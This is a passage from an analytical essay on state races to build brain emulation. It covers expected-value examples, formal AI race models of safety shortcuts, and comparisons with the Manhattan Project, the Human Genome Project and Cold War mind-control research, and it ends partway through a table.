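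Experimental data on how neurons behave is scarce, so this last ordering looks more likely than Sandberg's main figures suggest. Even so, the surprise might not be complete. If researchers first learn to predict the behavior of neurons in worms, flies and fish, and publish as they go, other teams will have most of the knowledge they need to follow the leader.

### A worked decision

A hypothetical state can start a 20-year crash program or wait. The program would cost $300 billion and have a 5 percent chance of producing a working copy of a chosen expert. There is a 10 percent chance that a rival will run a similar program with the same chance of success. Whoever succeeds first has a 10 percent chance of gaining a decisive lead, which would be worth $50 trillion to the winner and cost the other side the same amount. The program's cost is in line with the engineering estimates, but the other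 figures are illustrative. The example leaves out accidents and, unlike formal race models, fixes the rival's behavior in advance.

If the state waits, it loses only when a rival runs a program, succeeds, and gains a decisive lead:

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10 × −$50 trillion = −$25 billion

If it starts a program and the rival does too, each is equally likely to finish first, so the expected gains and losses cancel. It comes out ahead only in the 90 percent of cases where it has no competitor:

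0.90 × 0.05 × 0.10 × $50 trillion − $300 billion = −$75 billion

Waiting is better by $50 billion. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Crash program | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$75 billion | −$25 billion | Wait |
| Chance that a lead is decisive: 1 percent | −$277.5 billion | −$2.5 billion | Wait |
| Chance that a lead is decisive: 80 percent | $1.5 trillion | −$200 billion | Crash program |
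| Chance of a rival program: 50 percent | −$175 billion | −$125 billion | Wait |
| Program cost: $50 billion | $175 billion | −$25 billion | Crash program |

The chance that a lead is decisive matters most, because people disagree about it so widely. Someone persuaded by Hanson might put it at 1 percent, which makes the program worth $25 billion before costs, less than almost any estimate of what it would cost. If Shulman persuaded them instead, they might put it at 80 percent, which makes the program worth $2 trillion, enough to justify even a very expensive one. The cost determines whether the program is worthwhile only for people whose estimates are somewhere in between.

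The chance of success affects the program's expected value just as much, and it depends on which component is missing. An insight about cells is the breakthrough most likely to put one state far ahead, but it is also the hardest to buy. If that is the missing piece, the lead might have a 20 percent chance of being decisive, while $300 billion might buy only a 1 percent chance of success. The program would then be worth $100 billion, a third of what it cost.

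In this example, a rival's plans don't affect the state's choice, because the state values dominance as much as it fears being dominated. A state that cared only about stopping a rival would have much less reason to start a program. Its program would help only if both programs succeeded and its own finished first. Even if the rival were certain to run a program, the chance of that would be 1 in 800, and the state's program would be worth only about $6 billion at the original 10 percent chance of a decisive lead. If each program had a 90 percent chance of success, it would be worth about $2 trillion. Fear of a rival is therefore a weak motive while emulation is unlikely to succeed, but it could suddenly become a powerful one when success looks close.

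The example also gives a state that thinks a lead would probably be decisive a strong reason for secrecy. With an 80 percent chance that the lead is decisive, a crash program is worth $1.5 trillion if it doesn't provoke the rival into starting its own. If the rival is certain to find out and do so, the gains and losses cancel and the state is left with a $300 billion bill. It would do better to wait, and better still to agree on inspections that kept both sides from starting.

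## Race models and the effect of human-derived minds on risk-taking

Formal race models let each side respond to the other, whereas the $300 billion example held the rival's behavior fixed. Most assume a race is already under way and calculate how much safety each side will give up to win, so their results are mainly relevant to safety shortcuts and, to a lesser extent, secrecy.

### Capability, safety and enmity

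In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. They add that the model suits other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage, as the dominance premise claims it does for emulation.

Each team has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's technology works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

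How much a team can gain by taking risks depends on µ, the maximum capability. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. That is just enough to close the largest possible gap in capability if µ is 1, but if µ is 10, dropping precautions rarely changes who wins.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance at s = µ/(en), so safety falls as teams or enmity increase. The paper has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's.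 With µ = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is a race in which capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With enmity at 0.5 and µ = 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

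According to the paper's abstract, danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, but the paper's results are mixed. A race in which teams know no one's capabilities, including their own, is never more dangerous than the alternatives. At an enmity of 0.5, however, the risk in the paper's table is lower when teams know everyone's capabilities than when each knows only its own. The order reverses when enmity is at its maximum and capability matters more. With two teams and µ = 2, the chance of disaster is then 33 percent if they keep their capabilities private and 42 percent if they reveal them. Secrecy about an emulation program could therefore make a race either safer or more dangerous.

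Complete ignorance is a more realistic assumption than it sounds. Armstrong and colleagues point out that AI researchers in 2013 knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was, so they couldn't judge their chances. A state considering emulation today is in much the same position, since it knows how many microscopes it has but not how much detail a working copy of a brain needs.

### A leader and a follower

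With two teams whose capabilities are known, the result needs only a few lines of algebra. Let D be the leader's advantage in capability, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. The follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below s − D. It would then win and succeed with probability s − D. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which the follower values at s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile when

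s − D > s(1 − e), or s > D/e

The most safety the leader can afford is therefore

s = min(1, D/e)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the most care the leader can take without being overtaken is s = 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. At that level the follower gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by staying behind and could get no more than 0.2 by overtaking, so it does not overtake. If the leader took any more care, the follower would cut its precautions and overtake. Doubling the lead to 0.4 would reduce the chance of disaster to 20 percent, and a lead of 0.5 or more would eliminate it.

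This version assumes that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the first state's chance of winning is

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

The parameter m is called the decisiveness of the race. A state with a 0.2 advantage in k wins 60 percent of the time if m is 2 and 98 percent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety converges to min(1, D/e), its value in the simpler model.

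### If human-derived minds are safer

Both models assume that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. That may be too pessimistic for emulation, because a copied person starts out with human values. A new, unpublished calculation therefore changes the probability of disaster from 1 − s to d(1 − s), where d is the probability of disaster without precautions. The original model has d = 1, and a technology with d = 0.5 is half as likely to cause a disaster at any safety level s.

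The leader now succeeds with probability 1 − d(1 − s), and a follower that overtakes succeeds with a probability lower by dD. Overtaking is worthwhile when

e × (1 − d(1 − s)) > dD, or s > D/e − (1 − d)/d

The follower cannot go below zero safety, so it can never pass a leader whose safety is no higher than D. The leader can therefore always afford at least D:

s = min(1, max(D, D/e − (1 − d)/d))

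The lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5 throughout the table. The last column shows the chance of disaster if the leader kept its safety at 0.4 despite the change.

| Danger without precautions, d | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Chance if safety stayed at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 64% | 54% |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 0.20 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 60% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 40% | 30% |

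A slightly safer technology raises the total risk because it gives the follower more to gain from recklessness. At d = 1, a follower that drops every precaution gains nothing, since it would win the race and then certainly cause a disaster. At d = 0.9, it would have a 10 percent chance of success, so overtaking is more tempting and the leader has to take less care to stay ahead. The leader keeps cutting precautions as d falls, until the follower has none left to drop. Any further fall in d then reduces the total risk. In this example, emulation has to be more than a quarter less dangerous than the original technology before the race becomes any safer.

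That threshold depends on enmity. At e = 1 the leader is already at its minimum safety, so any reduction in d helps. Rivals who get along fairly well start out more cautious, so they have more caution to lose. At e = 0.3 a race with the same lead starts with a 33 percent chance of disaster, and d has to fall below about 0.42 before the total risk drops below 33 percent.

A lead of 0.2 also makes the effect look larger than it would usually be. If two teams draw their capabilities at random with µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the average chance of disaster rises only from 42 percent at d = 1 to 45 percent at d = 0.8. It returns to 42 percent at about d = 0.65 and falls to 33 percent at d = 0.5. The technology therefore has to be about a third less dangerous before the average risk drops below its level at d = 1.

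Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found a similar effect in a different model, where two states decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. Making the technology safer can tempt the states to deploy riskier versions sooner, which may cancel the safety gain or even increase the overall risk. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster because the car has better brakes.

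### Loyal emulations and enmity

Emulation could also change enmity (e). Emery-Xu and colleagues say enmity may be high because the states are already bitter rivals or because losing the race would greatly harm a state's security. They expect little corner-cutting in a race to build a new fighter jet, even between enemies, because losing would do relatively little harm. A state that believed the dominance premise would expect much greater harm if a rival emulated its best experts first.

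Control over the copies would make the loss harder to reverse. If a rival restored its emulations from saved copies whenever their views drifted, as Shulman suggested, a government that feared the rival's ideology would face millions of officials who never changed their minds. "Safe" in these models means only that the technology does what its owner wants, so safe technology could still be used against the owner's enemies. In the example with a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster rises from 60 percent when enmity is 0.5 to 75 percent when it is 0.8 and 80 percent when it is 1.

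There are also reasons to expect less enmity than this. A rival's emulations would still be human, so if they succeeded, the future would at least be shaped by minds that care about some of the same things. An AI that cared about nothing human could be worse for both sides. Shulman thinks closely coordinated groups of emulations could make global coordination problems easier to solve, but that they could also override human values. If Hanson is right that customers abroad would share in the gains, a friendly state might lose very little by coming second.

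For long-standing military rivals, the fear of permanent defeat seems likely to outweigh any comfort they take in the winner being human. If emulation had d = 0.9 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of disaster in the example would be 72 percent, compared with 60 percent for the original technology. Emulation would have to be more than a quarter less dangerous than the original technology to make up for the extra enmity.

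### Are human minds the safer kind?

How far d falls below 1 depends on what the program builds. Salamon calls emulations a "relatively known quantity" and thinks people could prepare more of the safety measures before the technology arrives. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default* opposes the research but goes further in one respect, arguing that a true human emulation would amount to advanced AI whose values largely match our own.

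An emulation with human values could still be dangerous, since people with human values have started wars and run police states. It might also become less human over time, because it would be very powerful and cut off from ordinary life. Salamon warns that edited brains could "become inhuman fast". She also expects emulated researchers to design other forms of AI, so the risks of emulation would include the risks from those systems.

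The essay's more serious objection is that copies may be incomplete. If researchers cannot measure how some part of the brain works, they can train a machine learning system to fill the gap. The result might perform well without working as the person's brain did. The essay gives the example of a copy that behaves like a human for 30 seconds, then gradually diverges as its artificial learning rules take over. Because experimental data are scarce, the first human models will probably contain many such substitutes.

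This is a problem for the calculation above, which treats d as a fixed property of the technology. A faithful copy of a stable, decent person might have a low d, but a rushed program would be most likely to fill gaps with whatever worked, so its d would rise as its s fell. A race could remove most of the advantage of starting from a human mind, and governments that had heard emulations were safe might still cut precautions.

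Partial results could also create danger outside the program by helping developers of de novo AI, though opinions differ on how much they would help. According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, the neuroscientist Randal Koene and Sandberg concluded that emulation research might not help AI research much, since copying a brain may not require understanding its algorithms. This is more plausible for research that maps the brain's wiring than for a program that has to work out how neurons learn.

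### How uncertainty changes the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. In a less decisive race, the outcome depends heavily on luck, so giving up safety raises a state's chance of winning only slightly, and states keep their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness when researchers still have to search widely for an approach that works, and high decisiveness when a technology builds on an existing one.

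A government racing to build a human emulation today would have little reason to think that skipping a safety test had gained it a lead, because nobody knows which measurements a working copy needs. This could change after a convincing mouse emulation, especially if scanning were the main remaining obstacle. Progress would then depend on microscopes and staff, and each month saved would matter to the race.

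Decisiveness also affects whether secrecy is dangerous. In simulations with an enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race with public capabilities is safer than one with private capabilities when m is below about 6, and riskier when m is above that. Public knowledge discourages laggards from gambling in an uncertain race, but in a decisive one, closely matched rivals learn from it that any extra speed could win. Openness would therefore help most while emulation is still far away.

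The paper illustrates the dangers of private information with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States built up its own force quickly. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. The paper uses the launch of Sputnik in 1957 as an example of a race between close rivals that speeds up after a public success. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they do not test it. The missile case also shows a government buying more weapons because it overestimated a rival, which is different from accepting less safety in each weapon.

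Their basic model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a losing emulation program might also run dangerous copies while trying to catch up. They find that if both sides contribute equally to the risk and enmity is 0.9, each side's safety falls to 55 percent of its level in the basic model when nobody knows either side's capabilities, provided that level was below the maximum. A state's caution slows only that state, while its rival gets part of the benefit.

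In later models, close races are not always more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues allow the laggard to catch up over time, and find that this increases the shared risk when enmity is moderate. But when the rivals are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly capable, it may gamble while behind and become more careful once it draws level. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, the companies race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. If states behaved similarly, a government could correctly conclude that emulation was likely to leave it worse off and still try to develop it first.

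### An experiment with people

Direct evidence about how people behave in such races is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online, paired them, and told each to act as a company developing a technology. In each round, a participant chose Safe, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The company that went furthest won a prize, but a winner who had played Unsafe could lose all earnings from the task in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

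The researchers preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. People facing a maximum risk of 90 percent did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than people facing 60 percent, and a separate test of willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. In a later analysis of the same data, participants tended to copy their opponents. When the two were level and a participant had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

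The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After rounds in which both players chose Safe, participants who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Among participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and they caution against reading the associations as causal.

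The experiment does not test the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, because a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk. It does raise a doubt about risk compensation, which requires racers to notice how dangerous a technology is and adjust. If governments responded as little to a change in danger as these participants did between 60 and 90 percent, a safer technology would make the race safer, as in the last column of the table for different values of d. Copying a rival's risk-taking would also work differently in a secret race. Participants saw every choice their opponent made, but a government would have to guess whether its rival was cutting corners, and might copy shortcuts the rival had not taken.

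### What the models leave out

Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the states in their model are already in the race and have fixed budgets. They note that most states have never invested in a nuclear weapons program, and suggest that a model in which states choose their spending might explain why. They justify fixed budgets partly by arguing that technology races are usually too short for states to increase their spending much. That argument does not fit emulation, where a program might last for decades and a government could change its budget many times. The model also leaves out spying, voluntary disclosure and changes in decisiveness during the race.

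The simple race models also give the two sides no way to make an agreement. *The IAEA Solution* examines a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because both sides do better by keeping it.

The models also assume that everyone agrees on how dangerous the technology is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may determine the outcome. Governments could disagree widely about emulation, since one might see a copied officer as a trusted colleague and another might see the same copy as an untested machine. In the calculation with d, the side with the lower estimate of the danger would be more willing to take risks.

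Treating safety work only as a delay is another simplification. Emulating a larger mammal before a person would take time, but it might reveal faults that would otherwise ruin a human scan costing tens of billions of dollars. A government might do this work out of self-interest, however close its rival was. It would have much less reason to protect the person being copied. In the models, a disaster is equally bad for every state, but a damaged or suffering emulation might do the program no harm.

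## The Manhattan Project as a comparison case

Race models assume that states have already decided to compete. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how the American government decided to compete and what it did next. The project is the usual example of what a state can achieve quickly, but emulation resembles it in only some respects.

### What the project took

Physicists learned of nuclear fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus, in January 1939, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) divides those six and a half years into half a year with no serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment, and three years of major commitment. The government spent about $15 million in the first two periods and about $1.8 billion in the third.

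| Measure | Manhattan Project |
|---|---|
| Cost to August 1945 | $1.83 billion (about $30 billion in 2016 dollars) |
| Share of US GDP, peak year | 0.4 percent |
| Total cost as a share of one year's GDP | 0.75 percent |
| Peak workforce | about 125,000, in June 1944 |
| People employed at any time | about 500,000 |
| Scientists | 6,000-10,000 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium) | 60 percent of the cost |
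| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | 20 percent |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | 4 percent |
| Approval of full-scale plants to first test | December 1942 to July 1945 |

The Department of Energy's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), puts the cost at $2.2 billion. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009) gives the same total for 1942 to 1946. Stine also puts spending in the peak year at 0.4 percent of GDP, but dates the peak to 1946, while Ord dates it to 1944.

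In 2022, 0.4 percent of American GDP was a little over $100 billion. A $300 billion emulation program spread over 20 years would cost $15 billion a year, about a seventh of that. Its total cost as a share of GDP would be about one and a half times the Manhattan Project's. If the $300 billion estimate is right, a rich state could afford the program in peacetime. However, the first estimate for the Manhattan Project, according to Stine, was $148 million, about a fifteenth of the final cost.

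### Why the United States built the bomb

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and usually two more neutrons. If each of those splits another nucleus, the number of splits doubles at every step. A kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that works best in a bomb, contains about 2.6 × 10^24 atoms, so about 81 doublings would split them all.

The practical question was how much uranium-235 a bomb would need to keep too many neutrons from escaping and stopping the reaction. In 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated 44 tons. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a pound or two of nearly pure uranium-235 might be enough. In July 1941 Britain's MAUD committee settled on ten kilograms and thought a bomb could be ready in about two years. The Hiroshima bomb used 64 kilograms of enriched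 uranium, but Ord considers the British estimate close enough for practical planning.

Fear of Germany came before these calculations. German chemists had discovered fission in Berlin, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on a bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee, which began by spending $6,000. That year the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was trying to produce a chain reaction, thought the bomb might be "a chimera". As late as May 1941, scientific reviewers told Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, not to expect a bomb before 1945.

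The British calculation changed Bush's mind, and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war in December 1941. Roosevelt approved Bush's plans in January 1942 and full-scale plants that December. Gosling concludes that no single decision created the project. Still, fear alone had led to little funding, and the government committed serious money only once it also had a credible calculation and a war. A state that accepts the dominance premise about emulation today has at most the fear.

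### The mistaken race

Germany's atomic bomb program was far smaller than the American one. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) dates Hitler's decision against a full program to June 1942. German officials and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and arms factories needed the materials and workers. Werner Heisenberg, the program's leading scientist, also could not rule out that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. By Ord's figures, more than 99 percent of American spending on the bomb came after Hitler's decision.

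The Americans did not know this. Ord is surprised that Britain and the United States spied so little on the German program, given how much they feared it. According to Gosling, Allied fears lasted until 1944, when an intelligence mission called ALSOS investigated German research.

Work on the bomb continued after this news. Belfield recounts that the physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned from the project in late 1944, after a British colleague told him that Germany was not building a bomb. He was the only scientist to resign, and officials threatened to deport him if he told colleagues why. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes how officials had by then come to assume that they would use the bomb whether or not the enemy had one, and had shifted their attention to Japan.

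Belfield pairs Szilard's story with that of Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who worked on nuclear strategy in the late 1950s because secret estimates had convinced him that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. The 1961 count of four Soviet missiles showed that years of his work had rested on a false premise. Belfield draws three lessons for people working on AI. They should check that a rival is really racing before they join a race, be suspicious when officials demand secrecy, and remember that a crash program can't succeed without experts. The missile case supports his warning about secrecy, since the Air Force's estimates prevailed over Army and Navy doubts that few outsiders could hear, and the government classified the corrected count above top secret.

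A commenter on the essay replies that this is partly hindsight. The commenter argues that nobody in 1941 could rule out a Nazi monopoly on the bomb, and that the consequences would have been so terrible that building one first was the right decision. Belfield largely agrees that the scientists were arguably right given what they knew, but says that better information in 1942 or 1943 would have been valuable, and finds it telling that learning the truth changed so little. Another commenter objects that two chosen cases can't show that governments usually overestimate their rivals. Belfield accepts this too, and his own essay mentions an underestimate: the United States expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build a bomb.

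The hindsight reply is convincing for 1941 because the British calculation made a German bomb look achievable within a few years. It would not justify an emulation program now, when a rival would probably fail and a state has decades to find out what its rivals are doing.

How much the mistake mattered depends on what would have happened without it. Belfield thinks the project may have brought the bomb forward by a decade. *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* suggests a delay of several years, after which several countries would probably have built bombs at about the same time. If that is right, the American program gave the United States a temporary monopoly, which is what a state racing for emulation would hope for.

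### What secrecy achieved

Secrecy worked best against the American public and Congress. Many of the project's workers learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. According to Wellerstein, Roosevelt paid for early work from discretionary funds because Bush thought it would be "ruinous" to defend the request before a congressional committee. Bush estimated in December 1942 that the project would cost $400 million. Hardly anyone outside the project could object as the cost rose fivefold.

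Germany and Japan also failed to discover the project, but Wellerstein attributes this largely to their weak intelligence services, which missed several prominent leaks. The Soviet Union had much better spies. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report at about the time American scientists saw it. In 1943 Soviet physicists learned from spies that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium, a second material for bombs. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs supplied a detailed bomb design from Los Alamos. According to one Soviet estimate, the spies obtained 10,000 typewritten pages in total.

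The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the American test. Ord reports that historians often credit espionage with saving the Soviets one or two years, which suggests that the American lead would have been five or six years without spying. Salamon's four-year lead therefore already reflects the Soviet theft of most of the important designs.

Ord thinks one of the most important secrets was that a bomb was feasible. Until Hiroshima, any government that started a program risked spending a fortune and getting nothing. Once the United States had used the bomb, the Soviet Union knew that enough effort would succeed, and immediately expanded its program. The first owner of a human emulation would face the same problem, since any use that rivals noticed would show them that emulation was possible.

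### How well the comparison fits emulation

The analogy is weakest on theory. By 1941 physicists could measure how readily uranium split and calculate roughly how much of it a bomb would need. They later discovered that plutonium from reactors contained an impurity that would have made the simple bomb design fizzle, so Los Alamos had to develop a much harder one. But they could identify the problem and say what a solution had to do. Neuroscientists cannot yet say what to measure at each synapse, or how accurately, for a copied engineer to keep her skills. A government considering emulation is closer to Roosevelt's position in 1940 than in 1942, and it would be sensible to spend money on experiments with worms, flies and fish before building an industry of microscopes.

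A bomb also has an obvious test, and long before the first explosion, managers could judge each method by how much uranium-235 it produced. An emulation program could count the neurons it had traced, but nobody knows how that number relates to a working mind. The state could test a copy by asking it to do the original person's job, but only once the copy was finished. Until then, managers would have little basis for dropping weak teams, and money would tend to go to imaging because its output is easy to count.

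Shortcuts would be especially damaging without good early tests. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, skipped the small pilot plants that engineers normally build first. Gosling says this broke with all manufacturing practice and caused repeated shutdowns and endless troubleshooting. A program that scans its chosen expert too early can't fix its mistake the way engineers can repair a faulty plant, because the scan destroys the brain.

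The first country to build the bomb had an advantage that the first to emulate a brain would not, which was control of a scarce material. The United States had 1,200 tons of high-grade uranium ore stored on Staten Island, while a shortage of uranium held back the Soviet Union and Japan. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore. Soviet spies could steal designs, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors. Emulation needs microscopes and computer chips, which have many other uses, and its scarcest input is probably trained people. The Manhattan Project employed at least 6,000 scientists, more than ten times the number who now work directly on brain emulation. A crash program to emulate a brain could outbid rivals for specialists, but it could not control the supply of a material they needed. The program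 would also be more vulnerable to theft. A human model of 1-3 petabytes would take nine days to four weeks to copy over a ten-gigabit connection, and the thief would then need only enough computers to run it.

The project's use of parallel routes is a better guide. In May 1942 its leaders could not tell which of four ways of making bomb material would work, so they recommended pursuing all four. If each had an even chance and the chances were independent, at least one would succeed with probability

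1 − 0.5⁴ = 94 percent

A crash program could fund several scanning methods for the same reason. But emulation needs scanning, cell models and computers, and a good scanner can't make up for a bad cell model. If each component has an even chance of success, the program has a 12.5 percent chance of getting all three. Trying four independent scanning methods would raise this to 23 percent, and adding more could never raise it above 25 percent. Parallel spending would help most if several teams could also try different ways of working out how neurons behave.

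A project that starts by pursuing every route can still drop the best one. The Manhattan Project canceled its centrifuge, which separates uranium by spinning it as a gas, in November 1942 because prototypes kept breaking. Ord notes that small teams got centrifuges working after the war with fairly minor changes, and that the machines proved about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. A rushed emulation program could similarly abandon a promising imaging method.

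Partial success was worth much less in a bomb program than it would be in brain emulation. A uranium bomb with too little uranium does not explode, although the research could lead to reactors for power or ships. Maps of brain tissue can help doctors and neuroscientists, and AI developers may find uses for models of small circuits. These benefits make brain research easier to fund even if funders do not believe emulation would bring dominance. They also weaken the case for a secret crash program, because scientists and companies that could use the early results would want them published.

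An emulation program would also lack the authority that a war provides. During the war, Groves could obtain land and scarce supplies quickly, and Congress was willing to fund a project it did not understand. War would not necessarily help, though. Germany rejected a program that might take four years because the result would come too late, and an emulation program might take decades. The Apollo program is a closer precedent for raising the money. Stine puts its peak at the same 0.4 percent of GDP, spent in peacetime after Soviet successes in space. But Apollo had a simple public goal. A democratic government could probably spend that much on emulation openly, or a much smaller sum in secret. A state whose leaders control the budget without real oversight would have more freedom to spend large sums in secret.

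The last comparison, dependence on open foreign science, holds up well. The American project began with a German discovery, French measurements of the neutrons that fission releases, and a British design argument. Bush blocked further publication on uranium in 1940, when much of the basic physics was already public. Closing research off also let errors survive. British and German physicists both underestimated graphite, a material that slows neutrons in a reactor. The Americans corrected the British, but the Germans never discovered their mistake and had to rely on heavy water, which was harder to obtain. An emulation program that cut itself off now would miss corrections as well as discoveries, in a field where most of the basic measurements have not yet been made. A sensible state would keep its scientists publishing until it thought it had learned enough from everyone else, so secrecy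 is more likely late in a program than early.

### The Human Genome Project

Wellerstein suggests the Human Genome Project as a possible alternative model for large scientific efforts. The project aimed to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. It ran from 1990 to 2003 and had a planned budget of about $3 billion. Wellerstein describes it as a long collaboration among government laboratories, academic scientists and companies that produced few immediate practical results but created new tools and methods.

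The Human Genome Project resembles brain mapping more closely than the Manhattan Project does. Laboratories in several countries did the work in peacetime, with money from ordinary research budgets and charities. They needed machines and skilled staff but no scarce material. Individual genes were useful long before the whole sequence was ready, and in 1996 the laboratories agreed to release new sequence data within a day. The definition of completion was also somewhat arbitrary. The project declared success in 2003 with about 8 percent of the genome unsequenced, and other researchers did not fill the gaps until 2022. A connectome program could likewise announce a "whole" brain while parts of it were missing.

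The Human Genome Project also became a race in 1998, when a company called Celera set out to sequence the genome faster with a different method. The public project brought its own deadline forward by two years. Its scientists kept publishing rather than working in secret, partly to stop a company from controlling the data. If states compete over connectomes, outsiders will plausibly see similar public deadlines, rival methods and arguments over who may use the results.

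The Human Genome Project differs from emulation on the two points that matter most for a crash program. Biologists in 1990 knew what they had to read and roughly how to read it, so their theoretical understanding was much closer to what physicists had for the bomb than to what researchers have for emulation. And no government had reason to think that the first country with a genome sequence could dominate the others. The project is a good guide to how people might organize brain mapping, but not to what a state would do if it believed the map would lead to a decisive advantage.

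### What one wartime case can support

The Manhattan Project shows that a democratic state can hide an enormous program from most of its legislature, cut normal engineering tests, and keep going after the original threat is gone, but it does not show how often states do this. Ord treats the war as something of a natural experiment, since all five major powers worked on the bomb and only the United States fully committed to it before 1945. Britain lacked the resources, Japan had more urgent needs, Germany thought the bomb would come too late, and the Soviet Union was fighting an invasion. The five cases are not independent, because all five governments were responding to the same discovery in the same war, but they do suggest that most states hold back even when physics implies that a weapon will work.

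The case also shows that a crash program doesn't require a real race. The United States hurried because it feared a German bomb program that barely existed. The Soviet Union, then a US ally, expanded its research in 1942 after learning that others were working on a bomb. A false report about a rival's emulation program could have a similar effect. But the false belief about Germany led to a $2 billion program only after physicists had calculated that a bomb would work, and no one has made a comparable calculation for emulating a human brain.

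## Covert state research on speculative mind technologies

Governments have started small programs without anything like the physicists' calculation. During the Cold War, American and Soviet agencies funded secret research on truth drugs, hypnosis and psychic spying, often because they thought the other side was ahead. This research has little in common scientifically with emulation, but it shows how states reacted to rumors that a rival was learning to control or exploit the human mind.

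Four programs left enough records to compare. CHATTER was a US Navy search for truth drugs, and MKULTRA was the CIA's main program of research on controlling behavior. American agencies also studied remote viewing, the supposed psychic ability to describe a distant place, under several program names, ending with Stargate. The Soviet Union funded parapsychology, the study of psychic powers, and "psychotronics", the attempt to produce similar effects with devices.

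| | CHATTER | MKULTRA | Remote viewing | Soviet psychic research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1947-53 | 1953-64 | 1973-95 | Central coordination from the mid-1980s, official rejection in 1991 |
| Trigger | Reports of Soviet truth drugs | Fear of Soviet and Chinese "brainwashing" and LSD | Soviet psychic research | American psychic research |
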